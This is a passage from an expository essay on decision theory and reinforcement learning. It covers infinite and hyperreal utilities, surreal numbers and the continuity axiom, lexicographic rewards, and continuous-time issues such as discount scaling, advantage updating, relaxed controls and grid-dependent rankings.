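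### When the ultrafilter decides

The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. After n steps, the total is (n + 1)/2 if n is odd and −n/2 if n is even. The sum is therefore (ω + 1)/2 if the odd positions form a majority and −ω/2 if the even positions do. The rules for majorities allow either choice, and that choice determines whether the stream is infinitely good or infinitely bad.

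Ord responds by accepting only claims that are true on every ultrafilter. On every ultrafilter, this sum is infinite in magnitude, and adding 7 to one of its terms would raise it by 7. Its sign is indeterminate because the sum is positive on some ultrafilters and negative on others.

By this standard, one stream is better than another exactly when its running total is higher at all but finitely many steps. If its total fails to be higher at infinitely many steps, some ultrafilter contains the set of those steps, and the stream is not better under that ultrafilter. This is a strict form of overtaking, so, as Ord acknowledges, his standard ranks no streams that overtaking does not. The hyperreals add a measure of how much better one stream is than another. The table applies the method to two pairs of alternating streams.

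| First stream | Second stream | If odd positions are a majority | If even positions are a majority | Overtaking, as defined by Gale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | First better by 1 | Equal | First better |
| 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 0.5, 2, 0, 2, … | First better by 1.5 | Second better by 0.5 | Unranked |

In the first row, the first stream is at least as good on every ultrafilter but strictly better on only some of them. Ord's standard therefore does not determine whether it is strictly better or equally good.

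In the second row, neither Ord's standard nor overtaking ranks either stream higher, while average overtaking favours the first stream by 0.5. Ord suggests that averaging over ultrafilters might settle such cases. Giving the odd and even cases equal weight would produce the same 0.5, but he notes that a suitable average over all ultrafilters is hard to define.

An agent could instead adopt a single ultrafilter, which would give every stream a value. The resulting ranking would be complete, place a stream higher after any improvement, and stay the same under finite reorderings. But Zame's and Lauwers's theorems still apply, and nobody could work out the ranking in cases like these.

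The choice of ω as the endpoint is arbitrary too. Ord admits that he has no principled reason to prefer it to ω/2 or 2ω, which also lie beyond every finite step. Moving the endpoint by one step can turn an infinite loss into an infinite gain. For example, on every ultrafilter, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … equals −ω when added up to 2ω, which uses only the even-numbered partial sums, but +ω when added up to 2ω − 1, which uses only the odd-numbered ones.

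### The cost of a delay

Putting a 0 in front of a reward stream lowers its total after n steps by the n-th reward. A one-step delay therefore lowers the stream's utility by the hyperreal number that the sequence of rewards represents.

| Stream | Value | Value after a one-step delay | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, … | ω | ω − 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, … | ω(ω + 1)/2 | ω(ω − 1)/2 | ω |
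| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 1 − 1/2^ω | 1 − 2/2^ω | 1/2^ω |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | (ω + 1)/2 or ω/2 | (ω − 1)/2 or ω/2 | 1 or 0 |

In the second row, waiting a single step incurs an infinite penalty, which looks excessive for a method meant to treat all times equally. Ord replies that the delayed stream 0, 1, 2, … is also what remains after subtracting 1 from every reward in 1, 2, 3, …. Any ranking that counts every improvement must therefore place the delayed stream lower.

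This defence doesn't cover the third row, where the delayed stream has higher rewards from the second step onwards. But the loss there is infinitesimal, and rounding removes it. In the last row, the loss would be 1/2, the average reward, under Jonsson and Voorneveld's compensation principle.

### The continuity axiom

Infinite utilities conflict with the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose an agent values an endless stream of rewards at ω, a single reward at 1 and no reward at 0. The axiom requires that, for some probability p, a gamble that gives the endless stream with probability p and no reward otherwise is exactly as good as the single reward. But the gamble is worth pω, which is infinite for every positive real p and 0 for p = 0. An agent that violates the axiom seems to lose its main reason for calculating expected utilities.

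One reply is to keep the axiom but allow infinitesimal probabilities. With p = 1/ω, the gamble is worth exactly 1. Chen and Rubio take this approach, using the surreal numbers to prove a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

A surreal number is the simplest number between two sets of earlier numbers, a left set and a right set. If both sets are empty, the number is 0. If the left set contains only 0 and the right set is empty, it is 1. If the left set is 0, 1, 2, … and the right set is empty, it is ω, and putting ω in the right set gives ω − 1. This construction produces all the real numbers and all the ordinals, and it doesn't require an ultrafilter. With surreal utilities, Chen and Rubio's three coin tosses are worth 0.5ω + 5,000, 0.5ω and 0.5ω − 5,000, which ranks them as one would expect. The coin that lands heads 90% of the time, with ω for heads and −ω for tails, is worth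 0.8ω.

Surreal utilities are a good alternative to Ord's theory when an agent faces finitely many outcomes, some of them infinitely valuable. But Chen and Rubio leave infinite sums to later work, so their theory does not yet assign a value to 1 + 1 + 1 + …. It also requires the agent to have preferences about infinitesimal probabilities. Chen and Rubio give the example of someone who would accept a free ticket in a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number, but wouldn't pay any amount for it, however small. The example makes such preferences intelligible, although we couldn't test them with ordinary coins or dice.

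Another reply is to drop the axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* explains that Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that the remaining axioms still lead to expected utility, but with utilities that are lists of real numbers, in which later entries only break ties. In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, Pedersen and Alexander (2025) replace the usual axioms with coherence. Roughly, an agent's preferences are coherent if no finite set of trades it would accept adds up to a loss. They prove that an agent with complete, coherent preferences over gambles always maximizes an expected utility, if the utilities can come from a number system larger than the reals.

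These theorems answer the objection by showing that the case for expected utility does not depend on continuity. But they don't support Ord's particular values, because they combine only finitely many gambles at a time and so leave open how to add up infinitely many contributions.

The agent must also prefer any real chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. Ord concedes that his theory has this consequence but points out that very large finite rewards cause similar problems.

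### Preferences that real rewards can't express

Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues that some tasks require rewards outside the real numbers. For example, a robotic surgeon might be able to make an endless series of mistakes, each significantly worse than the one before, but all significantly better than killing the patient. Suppose that every significant difference changes the reward by at least a fixed amount r > 0. The reward for the n-th mistake is then at least (n − 1)r lower than the reward for the first. For large enough n, it falls below any real number assigned to killing the patient, so no assignment of real rewards works.

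The proof depends on the fixed amount r. Without it, penalties of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … for the mistakes and 1 for killing the patient order all the outcomes correctly, though the differences between later penalties become negligible. The case against real numbers is stronger if avoiding death has absolute priority even in choices between gambles, as safety had over speed in the earlier example.

Alexander also asks whether a very large finite reward could replace an infinite one. In his example, a red button always gives a reward of 1. A blue button gives ω on presses 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 on all others. If the designers replace ω with a million, the blue button is better at first. But after press 1,048,576, the next reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and the red button earns more than a million in that time. The agent should then switch to red, whereas under the original rewards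 it should keep pressing blue, because ω is more than red can earn in any finite wait.

Designers could let the blue rewards grow in proportion to the waits, but Alexander objects that this builds the right answer into the rewards, which is possible only in environments simple enough to understand fully. In his example, the policy that is ahead can also depend on the endpoint. After n steps, always pressing blue earns ω times about log₂ n, and always pressing red earns n. Blue is ahead at every finite step and at n = ω, but red is ahead at n = ω².

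Alexander concludes that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence, since a generally intelligent agent should at least be able to attempt tasks with infinite stakes. This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, which limits the preferences that rewards can express. An agent trained with real rewards might still learn to understand and attempt them.

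### Learning with infinite values

Allowing infinite utilities doesn't guarantee a best policy. The earlier agent that earns 1 − 1/k for first acting at step k still has none. The hyperreals contain 1 − 1/ω, which is larger than all these rewards, but no policy earns it because the agent can only act at a finite step.

With hyperreal utilities, existence proofs also can't assume that every bounded set has a least upper bound. Every bounded set of real numbers has one, and the proof for continuous utilities starts from the least upper bound of the policies' values. In the hyperreals, ω is an upper bound for the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, …, but so are ω − 1, ω − 2 and ω/2, and there is no smallest upper bound.

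Learning algorithms have a further problem because they usually approach the correct values through a series of small corrections. Suppose that each update halves the error. Among the real numbers, errors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … converge to zero. Among the hyperreals they don't, because they never fall below 1/ω. An initial error of ω is still infinite after any finite number of updates. *Completeness of Ordered Fields* (2011) proves that in a class of number systems that includes the hyperreals, a sequence can converge only if it eventually stops changing.

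Lists of real numbers avoid this problem, because an algorithm can learn each entry separately. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that a finite MDP with such lists as rewards has a deterministic stationary policy that is best from every starting state, if the discount factor for each entry is below 1. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, under standard conditions, a learning algorithm converges to a best policy. The algorithm first learns which actions are best for the first entry, then learns the second entry using only those actions, and so on. The proof also covers undiscounted rewards if every policy is certain to reach a terminal state.

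Alexander considers a similar system, formal Laurent series, which contains numbers such as 3ω² − ω + 5 + 2/ω. A program can store each number as a list of coefficients and compare two numbers term by term. But the system has no number between the finite ones and the multiples of ω, so it cannot represent Ord's value of the St. Petersburg game. The hyperreals include such numbers, but Alexander thinks they will probably never be practical as rewards, because a program would need an ultrafilter that nobody can specify. He finds the surreal numbers more promising, though still far from practical.

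A program rarely needs any of these systems for a known, finite MDP. If a stationary policy's expected rewards converge to a constant, its average reward and bias determine its hyperreal value up to an infinitesimal, and a program can calculate both exactly. If the rewards keep cycling, as in 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the finite part of the value depends on the ultrafilter. In this example, it is either 0 or 1/2, and the bias is their average, 1/4.

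## Discrete steps and continuous time

The agents so far have acted in discrete steps. Many systems an agent might control, such as robots and engines, change continuously, and the step length is only a choice about how often the agent observes and acts. Shortening the steps leaves most discounted values almost unchanged if the rewards and the discount factor are adjusted to match the new step length. But in continuous time, an agent may have no best policy even when it discounts and has only two actions.

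### From a sum to an integral

In continuous time, a reward rate r(t), measured in reward per second, replaces the reward per step. The value of a course of events is

∫ e^(−ρt) r(t) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity

where ρ > 0 is the discount rate. The weights e^(−ρt) have a total integral of 1/ρ. If the rate never exceeds R in absolute value, the integral therefore exists and lies between −R/ρ and R/ρ, which is the continuous version of the geometric bound.

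To see how this relates to a discounted sum, suppose that each step lasts d seconds and that the reward rate has a constant value rₖ during step k. This step runs from time (k − 1)d to time kd, so it contributes

e^(−ρd(k−1)) × rₖ (1 − e^(−ρd))/ρ

to the integral. The integral is therefore a discounted sum with discount factor g = e^(−ρd). The reward for step k is rₖ(1 − e^(−ρd))/ρ, which is close to rₖd when the steps are short.

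Both the discount factor and the rewards have to change with the step length. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of g = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds. By a common rule of thumb, its horizon is 1/(1 − g) = 100 steps, or 10 seconds. The last two columns of the table use the adjusted g from the third column.

| Step length | Horizon if g stays at 0.99 | g adjusted to keep ρ fixed | Discounted sum of 1 per step | Discounted sum of 1 per second |
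|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 10 s | 0.99 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 s | 1 s | 0.9990 | 995 | 9.95 |
| 0.001 s | 0.1 s | 0.9999 | 9,950 | 9.95 |

If the discount factor g stays at 0.99 while the steps become a hundred times shorter, the agent becomes a hundred times more short-sighted. If designers adjust g but still give a reward of 1 per step, the discounted sum grows without limit as the steps shrink. This distorts choices whenever some rewards are one-off. A bonus of 50 for finishing a task is worth half as much as the per-step rewards combined at the longest step length, but only about 0.5% as much at the shortest.

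*Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) describes a controller whose designers choose the discount factor g so that 1/(1 − g) steps always cover the same physical time. It also explains that shorter steps make it harder to learn which action produced a result, because more actions fit into the same horizon.

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove that if rewards and dynamics are smooth enough, these adjustments make a policy's value converge to its continuous-time value as d tends to 0. *Discretization error from regularized Reinforcement Learning to continuous-time stochastic control* (2026) bounds the loss from finding the best policy for either the discrete-time or the continuous-time version of a problem and using it in the other.

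Even with a fixed discount rate, the per-step discount factor g tends to 1 as the steps shrink. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) notes that this can undermine convergence proofs in which each pass multiplies the error by g. It proves guarantees that don't get worse with shorter steps, for states that follow a stochastic differential equation, which combines smooth drift with continuous random noise. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) seeks similar guarantees for regret, the reward lost while learning. One earlier bound contains the fourth power of the number of steps, so making the steps ten times shorter over the same running time multiplies that factor by 10,000.

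### When single actions stop mattering

Q-learning estimates the value of taking an action for one step and behaving optimally afterwards. The shorter the step, the less the choice of action affects this value.

*Advantage Updating* (Baird, 1993) illustrates the problem with an agent at position x that chooses its velocity u and has a reward rate of −x² − u². Without discounting, the best velocity is −x and the best total reward is −x². If the agent starts at x = 1 and stands still for d seconds before behaving optimally, it receives −d while it waits and −1 afterwards, so waiting lowers its total reward by d. With d = 0.0001, waiting has a value of −1.0001 and moving immediately has a value of −1, while the values of the positions between 0 and 1 range from 0 to −1. A neural network that estimates these values with errors of 0.001 will often rank waiting above moving.

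Tallec and colleagues prove that, in smooth environments without randomness, the value of any action differs from the state's value by at most an amount proportional to d. As d approaches zero, all actions in a state come to have the same value, so Q-learning doesn't exist in continuous time. The agent's utility is still well defined, though, and different policies can have very different values. For example, an agent that waits at x = 1 for a thousand seconds loses 1,000, however short its steps are.

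Baird's remedy is to subtract the value of the state and divide by the step length:

A(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / d

where Q is the action value and V the state value. In the example, the advantage A of waiting is about −1 for every short step length. Baird's algorithm learns V and A separately. In his simulations with noise or short steps, it learned more than 100,000 times faster than Q-learning. Harmon, Baird and Klopf (1994), in *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, found that it converged at every step length they tried, while Q-learning failed to converge when the steps were short.

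Tallec and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks and found that two other parts of the algorithm also had to change.

- **Learning rates** must shrink in proportion to d. If they shrink faster, the network never moves from its starting point in the limit. If they shrink more slowly, its parameters can become infinite in an arbitrarily short time.
- **Exploration** must persist across steps. Many algorithms explore by occasionally taking a random action, but with very short steps the random actions average out. An agent that normally moves at velocity 1, and 10% of the time picks 1 or −1 at random, ends up moving steadily at 0.9. Tallec and colleagues add random disturbances that last for a fixed physical time.

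They tested the method on simulated tasks such as balancing a pendulum and walking. On three of the five tasks with continuous actions, it performed reasonably at all step lengths. The algorithm they compared it with did worse on two tasks as the steps shrank. They had adjusted its discount factor, so short-sightedness can't explain the result. On a task with a running robot, their own method's performance also depended on the step length. They suggest that the value may change abruptly between similar states in this task, because the robot can settle into quite different ways of moving, whereas their theory assumes smooth values.

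Recent work mostly builds on the advantage per second. Policy gradient methods can use it without dividing by d, because they add up Q − V over all steps. Each term shrinks in proportion to d, but the number of terms grows in proportion to 1/d, so the sum has a limit. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives the gradient this way.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm*, replace V and A with a single function, V + A/ρ, where A is taken in the limit as d tends to 0. This function ranks actions in the same order as A, and the differences between actions don't shrink with the step length. Yao and colleagues also show that shorter steps can make learning worse when the amount of data is fixed. In d seconds, drift moves the state by an amount proportional to d, but noise moves it by an amount proportional to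 √d. Estimating the drift by dividing the observed change by d therefore leaves an error with variance proportional to 1/d. With steps a hundred times shorter, the estimate needs about a hundred times as many samples to be equally accurate.

### Rewards that never fade

An infinite sum of rewards can converge only if the rewards tend to zero, but the integral of a reward rate can converge even if the rate doesn't tend to zero. Suppose the rate is 1 for the first half second after time 1, for the first quarter second after time 2, for the first eighth of a second after time 3, and so on, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, although the rate keeps returning to 1. The rate can even be unbounded. If it is 2ⁿ for the first 1/4ⁿ seconds after each time n = 1, 2, 3, …, and 0 otherwise, the total is again 1. An integral can also converge because positive and negative rewards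 cancel. A reward rate of sin(t²) keeps swinging between −1 and 1, but its integral from 0 to infinity converges to about 0.63.

In a discrete-time model of the first example, the total reward depends on how each step's reward is defined. Integrating the rate over each second gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, which has the correct total of 1. Using the rate at the start of each second gives 1, 1, 1, …, which has an infinite total.

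If the rate can't change by more than L per second, however, the total can converge only if the rate tends to zero. Each time the rate returns to a height h, it adds at least h²/(2L) to the total while it falls back to zero, and a convergent integral can't contain infinitely many such contributions.

### Always better to switch faster

Discounting bounded rewards guarantees a best policy in discrete time if there are finitely many actions and percepts. In continuous time, a best policy may not exist. Suppose an agent starts at x = 0, can move only at velocity 1 or −1, and receives a reward of −x² per second, discounted at rate ρ. The agent can bring its total reward as close to zero as it likes by switching direction more often, but no policy achieves exactly zero because the agent can't stay still.

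If the agent switches direction every h seconds, x moves back and forth between 0 and h. The average of x² is h²/3, so the discounted cost is about h²/(3ρ). With ρ = 0.1, switching every 0.1 seconds costs about 0.033, and switching every 0.01 seconds costs about 0.00033. The agent can bring the cost as close to 0 as it likes by switching faster, but it can't reach 0, because x would have to stay at 0 and neither velocity allows that. Aurell (2016), in *Relaxed optimal control*, proves the same for a version that lasts one second and has no discounting, so the infinite horizon isn't what makes zero cost unreachable.

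The discrete-time proof relied on an agent having only finitely many plans for the first n steps. In continuous time, the agent can switch at any moment, so it has infinitely many plans even for the first second. As it switches faster, its path approaches x = 0, but the policies don't approach any policy that would produce the path x = 0.

Allowing velocities between −1 and 1 solves this problem, because the agent can choose 0. But intermediate actions don't always help. In an example from *Optimal control problems with oscillations, concentrations and discontinuities* (2018), the penalty per second is (u² − 1)² + x², where u is the velocity. Standing still at x = 0 gives a penalty of 1 per second, while switching rapidly between 1 and −1 near x = 0 gives almost none.

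Henrion and Pauwels (2014), in *Linear conic optimization for nonlinear optimal control*, give a condition that explains both examples. For a broad class of finite-horizon problems, a best policy exists if, for every mixture of actions, some single action moves the state in the same way at no greater cost. With only velocities 1 and −1, no single action moves the state like an equal mixture of the two. In the second example, velocity 0 does, but at a higher cost.

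### Relaxed controls

Control theorists restore a best option by allowing relaxed controls, in which the agent chooses a mixture of actions at every moment. The state then moves at the mixture's average velocity, and cost accumulates at the mixture's average rate. In the switching example, an equal mixture of 1 and −1 keeps x at 0 and has zero cost, so it is optimal.

Relaxed controls restore compactness. To construct one, we divide time into short intervals and record the share of each interval that the agent spends on each action. As the agent switches faster between two actions, both shares approach 1/2 in every interval, and these limiting shares define a relaxed control. Henrion and Pauwels state that a best relaxed control always exists in their class of problems. *On Infinite Linear Programming and the Moment Approach to Deterministic Infinite Horizon* (2017) applies the same construction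 to discounted problems that run forever.

A real agent can't take two actions at once, but it can approximate any relaxed control by switching between actions quickly enough. This result is known as the chattering lemma. *Multidimensional McKean-Vlasov SDEs with mean reflection* (2025) uses it to prove, for one class of random systems, that ordinary policies can get arbitrarily close to the lowest cost achievable with relaxed controls. Relaxation therefore adds the missing limit, which the agent can approach but not reach, without overstating how well the agent can do.

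This can fail when there are strict constraints. If x must be exactly 0 at all times, the equal mixture satisfies the constraint, but no ordinary policy does, even approximately. Henrion and Pauwels consider such examples contrived. *Young measure relaxation gaps for controllable systems with smooth state constraints* (2025) treats the question as important for motion planning in constrained systems.

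Actions that affect noise must be averaged differently. In another of Aurell's examples, the agent multiplies a continuous random disturbance by 1 or −1. Changing the sign of symmetric noise doesn't alter its distribution, so after one second x has variance 1 whatever the agent does. Averaging the multipliers 1 and −1 gives 0, which would incorrectly remove the noise. Averaging their squares gives the correct variance.

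Relaxed controls also give a meaning to randomized policies in continuous time. In discrete time, the agent can draw a new random action at every step, but in continuous time it would have to make uncountably many independent draws in any interval. Jia, Ouyang and Zhang (2025) explain in *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting process is not well defined. They instead let the agent draw an action every d seconds and hold it until the next draw. As d tends to 0, the distribution of the state approaches its distribution under the corresponding relaxed control, with an error proportional to d if the system is smooth enough.

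Random switching can have a far higher discounted cost than regular switching. If the agent in the main example tosses a fair coin for its velocity every d seconds, x is a random walk whose variance after t seconds is about td, and the discounted cost is about d/ρ². With ρ = 0.1 and d = 0.01, this is about 1, compared with 0.00033 for regular switching. Both costs tend to 0 as d shrinks, but the cost of random switching falls much more slowly.

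### Infinitely many decisions in finite time

An agent that switches actions at times 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on has made infinitely many decisions by time 1. Its history, written as a sequence of steps, is then infinite but covers nothing after time 1. A policy that chooses each action from a finite history doesn't specify what the agent does next.

The environment can cause the same problem. Suppose a counter starts at 1 and takes an average of 1/n² seconds to rise from n to n + 1. The average waits add up to about 1.64 seconds, so the counter is certain to pass every whole number in a finite time. Probability theorists call this an explosion. If each rise gives a reward of 1, the discounted total is infinite, because infinitely many rewards arrive while the discount weight is still well above zero. Discounting by time therefore keeps the total finite only if rewards arrive at a limited rate.

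If the reward rate is bounded instead, the integral up to the explosion is finite, but the model doesn't determine what the agent receives afterwards. After the explosion, the probabilities of the counter's possible values add up to less than 1, as predicted probabilities do when a hypothesis in a universal prior stops predicting. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) leaves out everything after an explosion and gives conditions that rule explosions out.

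The simplest condition is a limit on the rate at which the state can jump. *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) includes the standard proof for Markov chains. If the jump rate never exceeds q per second, each wait is at least as long as an exponentially distributed wait with mean 1/q, and infinitely many independent waits of this kind add up to infinity with probability 1. A chain with finitely many states always has such a limit. It is also sufficient for the chain to start in a state it is certain to keep returning to, because the waits in that state alone add up to infinity.

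Jump rates can also be unbounded without causing an explosion. *Sufficiency of Markov Policies for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives the example of a queue with many servers. Customers leave faster as their number grows, but no more can leave than have arrived, so limiting the arrival rate is enough to prevent an explosion.

*Discounted Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes with Unbounded Rates* (2011) uses a more general test. It requires a measure of size that is large in every state with a high jump rate, and whose expected growth per second is at most a constant plus a fixed multiple of its current value. For instance, if the counter takes 1/n seconds on average to rise from n to n + 1, its expected growth is n per second. The expected count then grows exponentially but remains finite at any finite time.

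Designers can require a minimum time between the agent's own switches. This also restores a best policy in the switching example, because it limits the number of switches per second and makes the set of possible switching times compact.

A penalty for each switch has a similar effect. If the penalty is 0.001 per switch and the agent keeps x between −h/2 and h/2, its average total penalty per second is h²/12 + 0.001/h, which is lowest when the agent switches about every 0.18 seconds.

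### Rankings that depend on the time grid

Step length can also change how reward streams rank. Overtaking leaves the streams 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 0.5, 2, 0, 2, 0, … unranked because the lead in total reward changes at every step. If we merge each pair of steps into one, starting with the first two, the second stream leads by 0.5 after every merged step, so overtaking ranks it higher.

| Grouping | First stream | Second stream | Better by overtaking |
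|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 0.5, 2, 0, 2, … | Unranked |
| Pairs from step 1 | 2, 2, 2, … | 2.5, 2, 2, … | Second |
| Step 1 alone, then pairs | 2, 2, 2, … | 0.5, 2, 2, … | First |

Grouping steps into pairs makes the streams comparable because the ranking then leaves out the running total in the middle of each pair. This removes half of the running totals, and the result depends on which half. Grouping can also reverse the ranking under average overtaking, which ranks the first stream higher with single steps but the second higher with pairs starting at step 1.

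Overtaking is more stable. If one stream is at least as good as another on a fine grid, it is still at least as good on any coarser grid made by grouping the same steps, because the differences in cumulative reward on the coarser grid are a subsequence of those on the fine grid. Grouping can still turn a strict preference into a tie. For example, 1, 0, 1, 0, … is strictly better than 0, 1, 0, 1, … under overtaking, but both become 1, 1, 1, … when the steps are grouped in pairs.

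In continuous time, we can avoid choosing a grid by tracking the running totals at every moment and averaging the first stream's lead over clock time. Suppose each reward arrives at the start of its step. If all steps last one second, the first stream is ahead by 1.5 half of the time and behind by 0.5 the other half, so its average lead is 0.5. If the steps on which it trails last three seconds instead, its average lead is (1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3)/4 = 0, and the streams tie. This seems right, because the comparison now depends on how long each stream is ahead, which is a fact about the streams, rather than on a modeller's choice of grid.

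Hyperreal values have the same weakness, which Ord calls the "grid problem". His value for an integral uses the running total only at whole-number times. If the reward rate is 2π cos(2πt), the running total is sin(2πt), which is 0 at every whole second, so the integral's value is 0. If we measure time in quarter-seconds, the totals at whole-number times are 1, 0, −1, 0, …, and the value depends on the ultrafilter.

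### What carries over

Grouping time steps doesn't change a discounted value if the modeller keeps track of each reward's date, because the discount weight depends on that date. For bounded rewards, the long-run average reward per second is also the same on every regular grid, because the rewards inside one group become negligible compared with the total time.

Several other results need only a change of notation. The horizon that contains half of the agent's discount weight is ln 2/ρ seconds, where ρ is the discount rate. This rate can still represent a constant risk of death, and exponential discounting is still the only time-consistent kind if weights depend only on the delay. Integrating gains and losses separately, instead of summing them, still shows whether an undiscounted total exists.

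The impossibility theorems for ranking discrete streams also apply in continuous time, because any stream becomes a reward rate if we hold each reward for one second. A ranking of all bounded reward rates that treated equal stretches of time equally and counted every improvement lasting at least a second would therefore also rank all bounded streams, treating all steps equally and counting every improvement. So no real-valued utility can represent such a ranking, and nobody can define one and prove from the standard axioms of set theory that it is complete.
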